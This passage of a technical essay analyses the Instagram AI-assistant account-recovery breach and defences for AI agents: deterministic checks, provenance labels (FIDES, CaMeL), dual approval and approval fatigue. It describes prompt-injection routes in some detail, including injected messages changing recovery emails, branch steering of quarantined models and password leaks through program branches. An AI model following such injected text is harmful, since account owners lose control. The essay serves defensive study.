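The published videos show little persuasion. In the one that 404 Media describes, the hacker asks the assistant to link a new email address to the account, without inventing an emergency or hiding instructions. "Prompt injection" is an awkward name for this because the assistant's job was to act on requests from the people who wrote to it. The assistant itself made a mistake only if Meta had made it responsible for verifying their identities.

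Outsiders cannot tell whether Meta had done so, or whether other attackers needed cleverer wording, because the company has not published the assistant's instructions, its tool calls or the faulty code. Meta's description of the bug is consistent with several faults. The check may have been missing from one route through the software, or it may have run and returned the wrong result. The promise to "fix the authentication check" suggests that some check existed.

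Meta has an obvious interest in blaming an ordinary bug rather than an AI agent that could be tricked, because it was introducing AI agents for other companies' customer service in the same weeks. But it gave this account in a signed letter to a state attorney general, where a false statement could have legal consequences. Its central claim, that no working code compared the addresses, is also easy to believe, because such a check would have stopped the links from going where they did. Its further claim that the AI agent did nothing wrong depends on Meta's word.

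Both explanations may be partly right. Even if the assistant was supposed to refuse strangers and failed, the code behind it still carried out a reset that it should have blocked. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls", and this criticism applies whichever component was supposed to refuse first.

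### Why a deterministic check can still be wrong

If Meta's explanation is right, the failure was in the kind of code that is supposed to make an agent safe. A deterministic check is repeatable, but a correct one gives the verdict that the policy requires. Write g(a, r) for the verdict of the code on action a with recorded facts r, as before, and h(a, r) for the verdict that the people responsible for the policy would want. The check is correct if

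g(a, r) = h(a, r) for every a and r

Determinism doesn't imply this, since a program that allows every request is also deterministic. Bhattarai and Vu proved that a system with a proper gate never executes an action the gate has denied, but their theorem would not help here either, because the code never denied the attackers' requests.

For a reset link, the missing rule is a single comparison:

```
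require  standard_form(supplied_address) is in account.contacts
```

The check has to use the list of contacts as it stood before the conversation began. In the videos, the hacker first asks the assistant to add his address to the account. If the assistant could change the record, a check made a moment later would find the address there and approve sending the link to it. Meta mentions only the misdirected links in its letter, so it's unclear whether the record changed. A service that lets an agent change recovery addresses needs the stricter rules from the previous section, under which an existing contact must confirm the new address.

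In the videos, the hacker passed the one check that ran. The system sent a code to the new email address he had given and required him to repeat it in the chat. This showed that he could read mail at that address, but not that he owned the Instagram account. Engadget also reports that the assistant relied on the requester's location, which attackers could disguise. A rule that trusts such a signal can let the wrong person in even if it has no bugs.

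An even simpler design would have the tool accept no email address. The agent would name the account, and the code would send the link to the address on record, as an ordinary "forgot password" page does. A commenter on Schneier's post suggested much the same thing. The code would no longer need to compare a supplied address with the one on record, so nobody could forget to include that check. An owner who has lost access to her mailbox would still need another procedure.

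A faulty comparison in deterministic code fails every time, so an attacker doesn't need repeated attempts or clever wording, and a method that works once will work on every account with the same weakness. The same consistency makes the bug easy to find in testing. A single test that requested a link to an unregistered address and expected a refusal would have exposed it on the first run, provided that the test went through the same route as the attackers' requests. A model that wrongly agreed to 1% of such requests would probably pass that test.

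The repair is also more lasting. Schneier is right that nobody can list every way to talk a chatbot into something. A working comparison prevents this particular harm without such a list, because its result depends only on the address, whatever is said in the conversation. His conclusion that chatbots should stay out of account recovery follows only if the account's protection depends on the chatbot's judgement.

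### Why two-factor authentication helped

The bug let anyone with an email address set a valid password for someone else's account. The new password was enough to log in unless the account had two-factor authentication. In that case, login also required a code from the owner's phone, which the attacker didn't have. In the first section's notation, this rule is X ⇐ P ∧ S, where S is the code.

Meta gave this explanation in its letter, and the hackers who released one of the videos said their method had failed against accounts with two-factor authentication. Meta and the hackers had opposite reasons to distort the truth, so their agreement is some evidence for the explanation. The figure of 20,225 adds no further evidence, because Meta's count appears to exclude accounts with two-factor authentication. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to make clear that attackers had reset passwords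 on these accounts without taking them over.

The one reported exception is Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta. She said she lost a secondary account that had two-factor authentication, according to Android Authority. Neither she nor Meta has publicly explained how it happened, and the attacker may have used another method.

According to Krebs on Security, even a text-message code, the weakest second factor that Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack. That protection works only if the recovery tool cannot remove the second factor. People lose phones as well as passwords, so a company may well be tempted to let its support agent remove second factors too.

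### What the chatbot changed

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecommunications company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that impostors also deceive human support staff into giving away accounts. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot* asserts that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity before adding a new email address, but this is conjecture, and the history of customer support suggests otherwise.

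The number of victims doesn't prove that the failure depended on a language model. The 34,000 accounts average about 760 a day over the 45 days from 17 April to 31 May. At ten minutes per request, sixteen people working eight-hour days could have handled them all, and a large company could easily employ that many. All sixteen would have been less likely to make the same mistake for six weeks, but no evidence from this case can confirm that. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) argues that automation lets one flaw repeat thousands of times before anyone notices, but this would be equally true of automation without a language model.

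Speed is the better-supported difference. According to a security blog that Krebs quotes, recovering a valuable Instagram account used to take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. The assistant removed this delay, which was miserable for owners but presumably slowed thieves down as well.

The chatbot also let a hacker make the request in one ordinary sentence, but a web form with boxes for a username and an email address would have been just as easy to use and, with the same bug, would have sent the same links. If Meta's account is accurate, the conversation itself may have added little. The chatbot may have contributed less visibly if the engineers who built the recovery software assumed the chatbot would verify who was asking, while the chatbot's developers assumed the recovery software would. This kind of confusion over responsibility is common in software, but no public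 evidence shows that it happened at Meta.

Meta had advertised that AI could spot a takeover from a new location, a changed password and an edited profile. The attackers changed both the username and the password on more than 3,500 accounts, yet Meta dates its discovery to the day when instructions were spreading on Telegram. The attackers had disguised their locations, which may have removed one of the three signs. The system may have stopped other thefts that nobody heard about, but it did not stop this series in time.

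The assistant may also have helped many genuine owners. Meta told Isaac and Tan that its AI agents helped 30% more people in the United States and Canada recover hacked accounts in 2025 than the year before. Weighing that benefit against the breach requires knowing how often staff, the old ticketing system and the assistant each gave an account to the wrong person. Meta has published a figure only for the assistant during the six weeks it was failing.

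## Tracking where the values in an action came from

The password reset requests that worked at Instagram were well formed and were for a permitted action, but they contained the wrong email address. Comparing it with the contacts on record would have stopped them. That comparison doesn't help when an owner adds a recovery address, because a new address is never on record. The service can ask an existing contact to confirm the new address, but an agent that works on many websites will encounter some that don't. A policy gate on the agent's side then has to check where the agent got the address, because an attacker can put his own where the agent will look for one.

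### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control is a method from the 1970s that attaches labels to data and checks them before the data can have an effect. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft adapted it to AI agents in a system called FIDES (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). FIDES attaches two provenance labels to each value. The integrity label marks the value as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the confidentiality label lists the people or sites that may read it.

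A value computed from others inherits their labels. If z comes from x and y, then

- integrity(z) = T only if x and y are both T
- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

where ∩ means "whatever is in both sets". For example, only the shop may read the shop's password, and only the bank may read the bank's. If an agent writes a note containing both passwords, no site may read the note.

The gate checks these labels before every tool call. It looks at the label on each argument and also at the label on the decision to make the call, since an attacker might have prompted the call itself. Two rules cover most account work, where ⊆ means "is contained in":

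- change_recovery_email(address): allow ⇔ the decision is T ∧ the address is T
- send(data, recipients): allow ⇔ recipients ⊆ readers(data)

The sending rule would have applied when Comet put a stolen password into a web address and loaded it, because the address would have inherited the password's label and the attacker's server was not a permitted reader. But the rule would not stop Comet from changing a recovery email, which reveals no secret. Costa and colleagues point out that a secrecy rule alone limits what an attacker can achieve with prompt injection but doesn't prevent it.

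Labels are easy to carry through ordinary code, because an engineer can see which inputs affect which outputs. An engineer can't trace this in a language model, so the safe assumption is that everything in the model's context affected everything it wrote. After the model reads one web page, all its later output is untrusted, including its decisions, so the gate must refuse every account change. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents, makes the same point about email tools that check labels. An ordinary tool-calling agent could not usefully call one, because the check would always fail.

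### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

The way around this problem is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. The software developer Simon Willison proposed using two models for this, as Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, describes. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a system called CaMeL, which works as follows:

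1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen any emails or web pages.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model. This model has no tools and must answer in a stated format, such as an email address.
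4. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, with labels for where it came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees the answer.
5. Before each tool call, a short piece of code examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Willison's original design had no labels. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in it. In the example, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. Text hidden in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return a different address, so the document goes to the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms this formally for an example agent. Splitting the models stops injected tool calls, but injected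 content still gets through in any value the plan uses.

### How FIDES tracks labels

FIDES keeps the usual loop, in which the model proposes a tool call, receives the result and proposes another. If a result contains untrusted data, FIDES stores that data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model process it. It can also read the variable's contents, but the whole conversation then becomes untrusted.

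| | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| When it plans | Before any data arrives | One step at a time |
| What the planning model sees | The user's request | The request and trusted results, plus any variable it opens |
| If the next step depends on a message | The program follows a branch written in advance | The model can open the message but may lose access to sensitive actions |

Costa and colleagues also let a label record how much information a value can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to contain an injected instruction. A rule can therefore allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted text.

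### The address in Anna's message

Suppose a user tells her agent, "Update my recovery email to the address in Anna's message." Anna is her sister, who looks after the family's email and has just set up a new mailbox for her. In CaMeL's style, the privileged model might write this program:

```
message = find_message(sender="Anna")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the email address", message)
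change_recovery_email(address)
```

| Item | Origin | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to change the recovery email | User's request | Trusted |
| message | Mailbox | Untrusted |
| address | Computed from message | Untrusted |

The interpreter runs the first two lines because finding and reading a message changes nothing. It blocks the third line because the address came from an untrusted message, even though the user did ask for a change of recovery email.

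Now suppose a thief has taken over Anna's mailbox and sent the message himself, with his own address in it. The program and the labels are the same. As with the bill in Yu and colleagues' banking test, a rule about origins has to allow both changes or, to stop the thief, refuse the honest one too.

The user has to settle it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that gives her two ways to do so. She can approve the single tool call, or she can endorse the message, which relabels it as trusted. Endorsement saves effort when an email lists ten jobs, since one answer replaces ten. It is a poor choice for a recovery address, because the planning model would then treat everything in the message as trusted, including any text she had overlooked. If she approves the tool call instead, she sees the exact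 address. She may still not know whether it is the right one, because she asked the agent to copy it for her, so it would be wise to phone Anna and check.

If the user types the new address into the request, the address is trusted and the label rule lets it through. CaMeL and FIDES assume that the user is honest, which is reasonable for someone's own assistant but wrong for account recovery. The hackers who wrote to Instagram's assistant were its users, so either system would have labelled their addresses as trusted. A recovery service has to treat whatever requesters type as untrusted until they prove who they are.

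Tracking can also miss values that the model invents. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL and counts a value written directly into the program as trusted, so an address made up by the privileged model would pass. ROPE, a defence described in *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), would block that address because it allows a sensitive argument only if the value can be traced to the user, to a source with explicit authorisation or to an authoritative user record.

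CaMeLoT can also reject the program for Anna's message before the agent opens the mailbox. The program's text already shows that the address will come from the quarantined model. A model checker, which is software that examines every path a program could take, looks for a path that breaks a rule such as

Always(change_recovery_email ⇒ address is trusted)

where ⇒ means "only if". When it finds one, it returns the path to the privileged model, which can try again, perhaps by asking the user to type the address. To keep the search finite, the checker assumes that any loop might stop or continue at each turn, so it sometimes blocks a safe program.

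### Completed tasks and blocked attacks

Most of these systems have been tested on *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks involve office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Costa and colleagues ran the test with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

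| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, rules switched off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of its tasks. Adding label rules halved this to 42%, and FIDES brought it back up to 50%. Hiding untrusted text in variables lowered completion even without the rules, because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, which is better at reasoning, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%, so current models would probably lose less.

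The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the test used it, so no attack in the test could come through a field labelled as trusted. They also checked by hand the attacks that appeared to succeed, and did not count those that their rules permitted or that the test had misjudged. The result shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but in real use somebody has to decide in advance which fields an attacker could write to.

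CaMeL reduced task completion less, from 84% for an unprotected agent to 77%, according to figures cited in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026). These figures don't establish that CaMeL is the better design, because *AgentDojo* supplies no labels, so each team had to choose its own, and because results also depend heavily on the model.

Several of FIDES's failures in the banking tasks were refusals that its designers intended. One task asked the agent to update the user's details from a file, but reading the file made the conversation untrusted. In another task, the agent had to change the password if it saw a suspicious transaction. It looked at the amounts and dates, which were trusted, judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without opening the untrusted descriptions. This broke no rule, but the agent had ignored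 some of the evidence. In an office task, FIDES failed to return a password reset link from the mailbox because it could not tell trusted senders from untrusted ones.

Kolluri and colleagues object to comparing protected agents with an unprotected one that scores 84%, because that agent takes every action without asking, whereas real products often ask a person before each action with consequences. They therefore counted only the tasks that an agent could finish with no approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that must ask before every such action finished 24.3%. Label rules raised this to 35.5%, since the agent had to ask only when an action broke a rule. FIDES reached 50.1%. Prudentia, which tells the model about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them, reached 59.1%. Labels therefore save work for anyone who would otherwise require approval for every account change.

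### Browser and computer-use agents

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia as a browser agent, on copies of Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. They replaced all text written by the sites' users with variables and treated the buttons and other parts of the page as trusted. Across four models, attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases and never diverted Prudentia. With every model, Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, because injected text no longer diverted it from the task.

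However, the tasks were unusually favourable. The agent only had to post a comment or vote for a post, neither of which requires reading what other people have written. The researchers also knew which parts of each page came from users. An agent on an unfamiliar shop's website would have to work that out, and a wrong guess could lead it to trust an attacker's text.

Computer-use agents, which look at the screen and click, are harder to protect because neither label rules nor the policy gate's other rules can be applied to a bare click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the separation of the two models but leaves out the label rules. The privileged model has to predict what might appear on the screen and write a program with a branch for each possibility. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and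 4 for CaMeL on *AgentDojo*.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the separated system solved 62 (57%) of the 109 tasks that the same model had completed without protection, counting a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, it solved 31. CaMeL's design used 1.88 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) as the unprotected agent. FIDES's design used 29.6 times as many because it calls the planning model again at every step with the full history.

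Separation also left a weakness that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker can't add a step to the program, but a misleading image on the page can make the quarantined model return false information, which sends the program down the wrong one of its existing branches. They tried two defenses, checking the screen against the page's code and consulting a second model, but their attacks got past both.

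*WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) applies trust labels inside the browser more loosely. Its quarantined agent inspects and cleans untrusted content before returning it to the privileged agent. This is more flexible, but the protection again depends on a model's judgement.

### Where labels fall short

Untrusted labels spread easily and are hard to remove safely. In one Slack task, the agent fetched a list of channels it didn't need, and the list made the conversation untrusted. Costa and colleagues mention marking a document as trusted if a classifier finds no injection in it. This would let more tasks finish, but if an attacker's text got past the classifier, the system would treat it as the owner's.

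Information can also leak without being copied. Suppose a program opens one page if the first bit of a password is 0 and another if it is 1. Neither web address contains the password, but anyone who sees which page was opened learns that bit. Leaking a random 12-character password drawn from the 94 keyboard characters would take 79 such choices. FIDES tracks values that the agent passes along directly and does not stop such leaks. Costa and colleagues judged that a complete ban would rule out too much ordinary work. An attacker would have trouble exploiting this gap in CaMeL because he cannot get the privileged model to write such a program, though the model might still write a revealing branch without an attacker's influence.

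*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that refused requests can also leak information about the private text behind them to an outsider who sees their arguments, while seeing only the name of the refused tool is harmless. If a gate logs every call in full, the log therefore needs as much protection as the data.

Labels may get lost when an agent saves something to memory and uses it days later. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which reconstructs delayed and indirect flows of data from recorded runs. On 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed flows and false alarms. NeuroTaint's developers built the test themselves, around the kinds of flow that FIDES handles badly. Because NeuroTaint works after the event, it can show how an attacker's address reached an account but can't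 prevent this.

False content can do harm without breaking any rule. If an email contains an instruction to return an empty summary and the quarantined model follows it, the user receives an empty summary. A web page can also falsely report that a password change succeeded. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a milder case from *AgentDojo*. An agent booked the hotel its user wanted but quoted reviews in which an attacker had recommended another, and the test counted this as a successful attack. In simulations, Aljumaily and colleagues found that false content caused the harm that remained under their strictest gate, and they conclude that checking arguments further cannot remove it. They suggest having a person review even minor actions once the agent has read untrusted text.

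The last drawback is inflexibility, because a privileged model that writes its program in advance needs the format of each tool's output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents, which performed reasonably only after the researchers added this information to every tool description. They call this a modest, one-time job, which is fair for a company's own tools. But websites change their pages without notice, and a program written for an older version of a settings page may fail on the current one.

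The rule interferes most with tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues count 44% of the banking tasks as this kind, but only 5% of the office tasks. A routine password change usually isn't one of them, because the site's address can come from the vault, the new password from a random generator and the decision from the owner, so every value that matters is trusted from the start. The rule mainly affects requests like the one about Anna's message, where the agent has to take a recovery address from something it has read.

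## Requiring a second approval

A provenance label records that a new recovery address came from a message in Anna's name, but not whether Anna wrote the message. Someone other than the agent that read the message should decide that. Dual control makes an account change wait until two separate parties have approved it.

### Two people, or one person and a prompt

The US standards agency NIST defines *dual authorization* in its glossary as requiring the presence and actions of at least two authorised people, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. A colleague who approves every request without checking it does not meet this definition. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, lets each organisation choose which commands need two people. In the catalogue text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion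 harder and tells organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second person in an emergency.

Dual control is easy to confuse with two related rules.

| Rule | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dual control | Two parties must approve the same action | Two administrators approve a new recovery email |
| Separation of duties | Different people carry out different parts of a process | Whoever writes the gate's rules cannot put them into service |
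| Split knowledge | Each party holds a share of a secret that reveals nothing alone | Two administrators hold shares of the key to a backup |

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires dual control and split knowledge together when staff handle readable encryption keys by hand. According to WithPCI's *3.7.6 Split knowledge and dual control for manual key management operations*, simply cutting a key into two parts does not satisfy the requirement. If two people each hold half of a 128-bit key, either of them has only 64 bits left to guess. A better method is to choose a random number a, as long as the key k, and compute b so that

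k = a ⊕ b

where ⊕ gives 1 wherever the bits of a and b differ and 0 wherever they match. One person holds a and the other holds b. Each share alone is compatible with every possible key, which is what the PCI Security Standards Council means by shares that individually convey no knowledge of the key.

Dual control is more useful than split knowledge for account changes. Split knowledge protects a secret, but an agent in a signed-in session can change a recovery email without knowing any secret.

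Suppose a company has two administrators, Maria and Tom, and Maria's agent proposes a new recovery email for the finance director's account. The policy gate holds the request and sends it to Tom's phone. Tom calls the finance director to check the address and approves the change once the director confirms it. An attacker who has misled Maria's agent or stolen her laptop would still need Tom's approval.

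The company also has to protect the list of administrators. If Maria can appoint a third administrator alone, an attacker using her account can add a fake one and use it to approve his own request. Both existing administrators should have to approve any new administrator and any change to the phone that either of them uses to approve requests. With only two administrators, one illness could stop all work that needs both approvals. The company can reduce this problem by letting either administrator lock an account alone, because a mistaken lock is inconvenient but gives nobody access.

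*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), which describes Google's new security design, gives an example with a different second party. An AI sales agent tries to open a confidential strategy document. The employee who started the agent has to confirm that she intended this, which guards against a misled agent. The team that owns the document then has to approve the request, which guards against a dishonest employee.

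Someone who manages her own accounts has no second person, like Tom, to approve changes. She has to give the second approval herself, on a trusted prompt that the agent can neither alter nor answer. This is not dual authorization by NIST's definition, since only one authorised person takes part. It protects her against the agent's mistakes and injected instructions, but not against her own mistakes or a thief with her unlocked phone. A compulsory delay, like the hour Apple imposes when a phone is away from familiar places, gives her a chance to notice a mistake or a theft. She could also name a relative to approve recovery changes, if she trusts the relative to answer the phone and not be fooled.

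The prompt is useful even when the user has just asked for the change in the chat, because it shows what the agent is about to do, which her request does not show.

### What makes an approval count

The approver has to see the exact action and its target. An owner can check a prompt that gives the shop's name, the old address and the new one, but "Allow the agent to finish updating your account?" could cover any account change. DePriest (2025), in *The security principles guiding 1Password's approach to AI*, objects to asking for approval in a chat message, because the model may describe one thing while the user grants another. He wants the operating system or another trusted program to display the prompt. That program should take the details from the request, not the agent's description of it.

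The gate can then check the approval with a few lines of ordinary code:

```
valid(approval, action):
    require  approval.action equals action, including every argument
    require  approval.signer is an authorised approver
    require  approval.signer did not request the action
    require  approval is unused and has not expired
```

When someone uses her own agent, the agent is the requester and she is the signer. The second and third lines work only if the agent cannot produce her signature. A prompt on the same computer must require a fingerprint or a touch on a security key, because the agent could click an approval button itself.

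The last line sets the same limit that the recovery email rules put on a confirmation. The limit matters because people often give lasting permission when software offers it. In Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, 62% of users had switched off permission prompts at some time or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A service should not offer a "don't ask again" button for a change of recovery address.

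An approval should not expand what the agent may do. In Silverlock's access model, a person can approve a high-risk action only if the task's original limits included it. Anything beyond those limits needs a newly authorised task, so an agent can't gain wider powers by asking for them partway through a task.

A second approval adds little if the same mistake can lead both people to approve. The second approver may approve because the first already has, while the first relies on the second to look closely. If both read a summary by the same agent, one false sentence can mislead them both. The second approver should therefore get the facts from a source the agent can't edit, such as a call to the account holder at the number on record.

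### Approval fatigue

People who receive many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Silverlock cites User Account Control in Windows, which asked for confirmation so often that users began to ignore it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, the rate was 97%.

These rates don't prove carelessness, because an attentive reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they seem to read some requests, though they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

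A controlled study provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work in a test environment. At one point in each session, a permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing these prompts with automatic approval. But even a reviewer who caught five times as many dangerous commands would still miss about a third.

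The study is weaker evidence about rare requests, such as changing a recovery address, which someone may do once in several years. An email address is also easier to judge than a shell command. But the prompts have to stay rare, because an owner who sees the same window for every login and newsletter may approve an important request without checking it. A policy gate helps limit the prompts by refusing forbidden actions without asking anybody.

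### Human review with and without a gate

Aljumaily and colleagues tested how much a human reviewer adds to gates of four strengths. They built an environment with 13 tasks and 12 tools for actions such as sending email, deleting files and changing settings. They first ran the gates' code on 33 working variants of their attacks. Some variants disguised an argument, for example by adding the attacker's address to a list of permitted recipients.

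| Gate | What it allows | Variants admitted, of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Any use of a permitted tool | 27 |
| Simple argument checks | Permitted tools with arguments that look acceptable | 18 |
| Hardened argument checks | The same, with defences against disguised arguments | 6 |
| Task permissions | Only what the task needs, with limits on where confidential data can go | 1 |

#### Runs on two open models

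They then ran the tasks with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, testing each defence on 156 attack episodes and 78 ordinary ones per model. No human reviewer took part. The table shows how often the attacker reached his goal.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the model's prompt | 65% | 55% |
| Marking untrusted text, with a model-based detector | 10% | 0% |
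| Tool list | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 22% |
| Task permissions | 1% | 8% |
| Task permissions, marking and detector | 0% | 0% |

The strictest gate let through 14 attacks, all on one task. The agent had permission to write a report about pressure readings, and the attacker wanted the report to be false. The larger model followed the attacker's instructions in all 12 of its episodes on that task. The gate could not block these attacks because the user had asked for the report.

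The hardened checks did no better than the simple ones here because these attackers did not disguise their arguments. The attackers also reused fixed texts, so the detector's perfect score with the larger model does not show how well it would catch someone trying to evade it. The strictest gate's rates are low partly because the researchers used the same permissions to set the gate and to define an unauthorised action. Less predictably, this gate raised the smaller model's success on ordinary tasks from 50% to 71%, by blocking unauthorised actions that the model had attempted without any attacker.

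#### Simulations with an assumed reviewer

All of the results on human review come from simulations in which a formula stands in for the reviewer. The chance of catching a harmful request is

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93^k

where L is the average number of harmless requests per task and k counts the attacker's earlier attempts and the earlier requests for approval. With no harmless requests, the reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests at first and 44% after ten earlier ones. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session, so the formula may be generous.

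Aljumaily and colleagues rated harm from 0 to 10 and counted 8 or more as severe. Writing a file rated 3, and sending out confidential data rated 10. The reviewer saw every severe action that passed the gate, and also saw minor ones once the agent had read untrusted text. The attacker controlled the model completely and tried every attack he had.

| Gate | Severe harm, gate only | Severe harm, with reviewer | Mean harm, gate only | Mean harm, with reviewer |
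|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Tool list | 62% | 54% | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Simple argument checks | 62% | Not tested | 7.08 | Not tested |
| Hardened argument checks | 8% | 2% | 2.92 | 1.70 |
| Task permissions | 0% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.26 |

Human review alone failed in every episode because the attacker could keep asking. Even when the reviewer never tired, the attacker caused severe harm in 92.6% of episodes. The details of the formula make little difference, because a reviewer who misses 10% of harmful requests has a 93% chance of approving at least one out of 25, if the misses are independent.

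A reviewer who saw only severe actions made no difference behind the strictest gate, which had already blocked them all. The improvement from 0.69 to 0.26 came from reviewing minor actions after the agent had read untrusted text. This added 0.57 requests per ordinary task. A reviewer also partly made up for missing rules. When each of the strictest gate's rules had an 80% chance of being present, mean harm was 1.62 without review and 0.80 with it.

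A fixed limit on requests made human review much safer. After the reviewer had seen a set number of requests in an episode, the program automatically refused the rest. The table shows this limit's effect on human review without a gate.

| Requests allowed per episode | Severe harm | Mean harm | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 10.00 | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 9.80 | 99.5% |
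| 4 | 73.2% | 7.59 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 4.40 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 17.3% | 2.25 | 95.4% |

Combined with the strictest gate, a limit of one request cut mean harm from 0.24 to 0.04 and reduced completion of ordinary tasks only from 96.9% to 96.4%.

However, the limit resets with each episode, so an attacker who can start four independent episodes raises a 17.3% chance of severe harm to 53%. For account changes, the limit should instead apply to the account over days or weeks. An attacker could then use up the owner's requests and delay a genuine change, but would not gain control of the account by doing so.

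Saving the reviewer's time can also make one safeguard depend on another. In the simulations, the reviewer could skip most severe actions unless the agent had read untrusted text, which reduced the number of requests. But with the hardened argument checks in place, if the tracking of untrusted text failed completely, severe harm occurred in 7.7% of episodes, compared with 1.7% when the reviewer saw every severe action. A change of recovery address should therefore always need approval, regardless of its labels.

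Tests on real models also contradicted the simulation's assumption that attacks fall on a single scale from weak to strong. The smaller Qwen model followed half of the injected instructions that appealed to the document owner's requirements, but only 4% of those presented as urgent system notices. The exact simulated percentages deserve little weight, but the finding that unlimited human review fails does not depend on them.

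### A second model as approver in Chrome

The second approval can come from a model, which doesn't tire as a human reviewer does. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes one that Google built into Chrome's agent. A planning model reads web pages and proposes actions. Another model, the User Alignment Critic, judges whether each action serves the user's stated goal and can veto it. The critic receives only a description of the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a page cannot reach it directly. After repeated vetoes, the planner can return control to the user.

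Chrome also limits the agent to certain origins, which are roughly the websites that a browser keeps apart. The full design has one set of origins that the agent may read and another on which it may also click and type. The first version tracked only the set on which the agent may click and type. A model checks whether a new origin is relevant to the task, and the browser can then restrict the agent to approved origins.

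| Safeguard | Deterministic? |
|---|---|
| The critic's review of each action | No |
| Choosing which origins are relevant | No |
| Keeping the agent to the chosen origins | Yes, where the browser enforces it |
| Restricting web addresses that the model writes to known, public ones | Yes |
| Asking the user before visiting a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks | Yes |
| Asking before a sign-in with Google Password Manager | Probably, since the model cannot reach the passwords itself |
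| Asking before purchases, messages and other consequential actions | No, the agent "will try to pause" |
| Scanning pages for prompt injection | No |

Suppose the shop's customer asks Chrome's agent to check an order, and a seller's message contains an instruction to change her recovery email. An ordinary shop is probably not on the list of sensitive sites, and she has already approved the sign-in. The settings page has the same origin as the order page, so the agent is allowed to operate it. None of the deterministic safeguards stops the change, so only the critic and whatever detects consequential actions could still stop it.

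The critic would probably veto this change, since the user asked only about an order. It would have much more trouble with her request to use the address in Anna's message, because the action serves the user's stated goal whether the address belongs to Anna's new mailbox or to a thief. Chrome therefore has to ask her, but it may not recognise that it should.

Both models are versions of Gemini, so their errors may be correlated. Parker reports no error rates for either model or for the two together.

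### How often automatic approval fails

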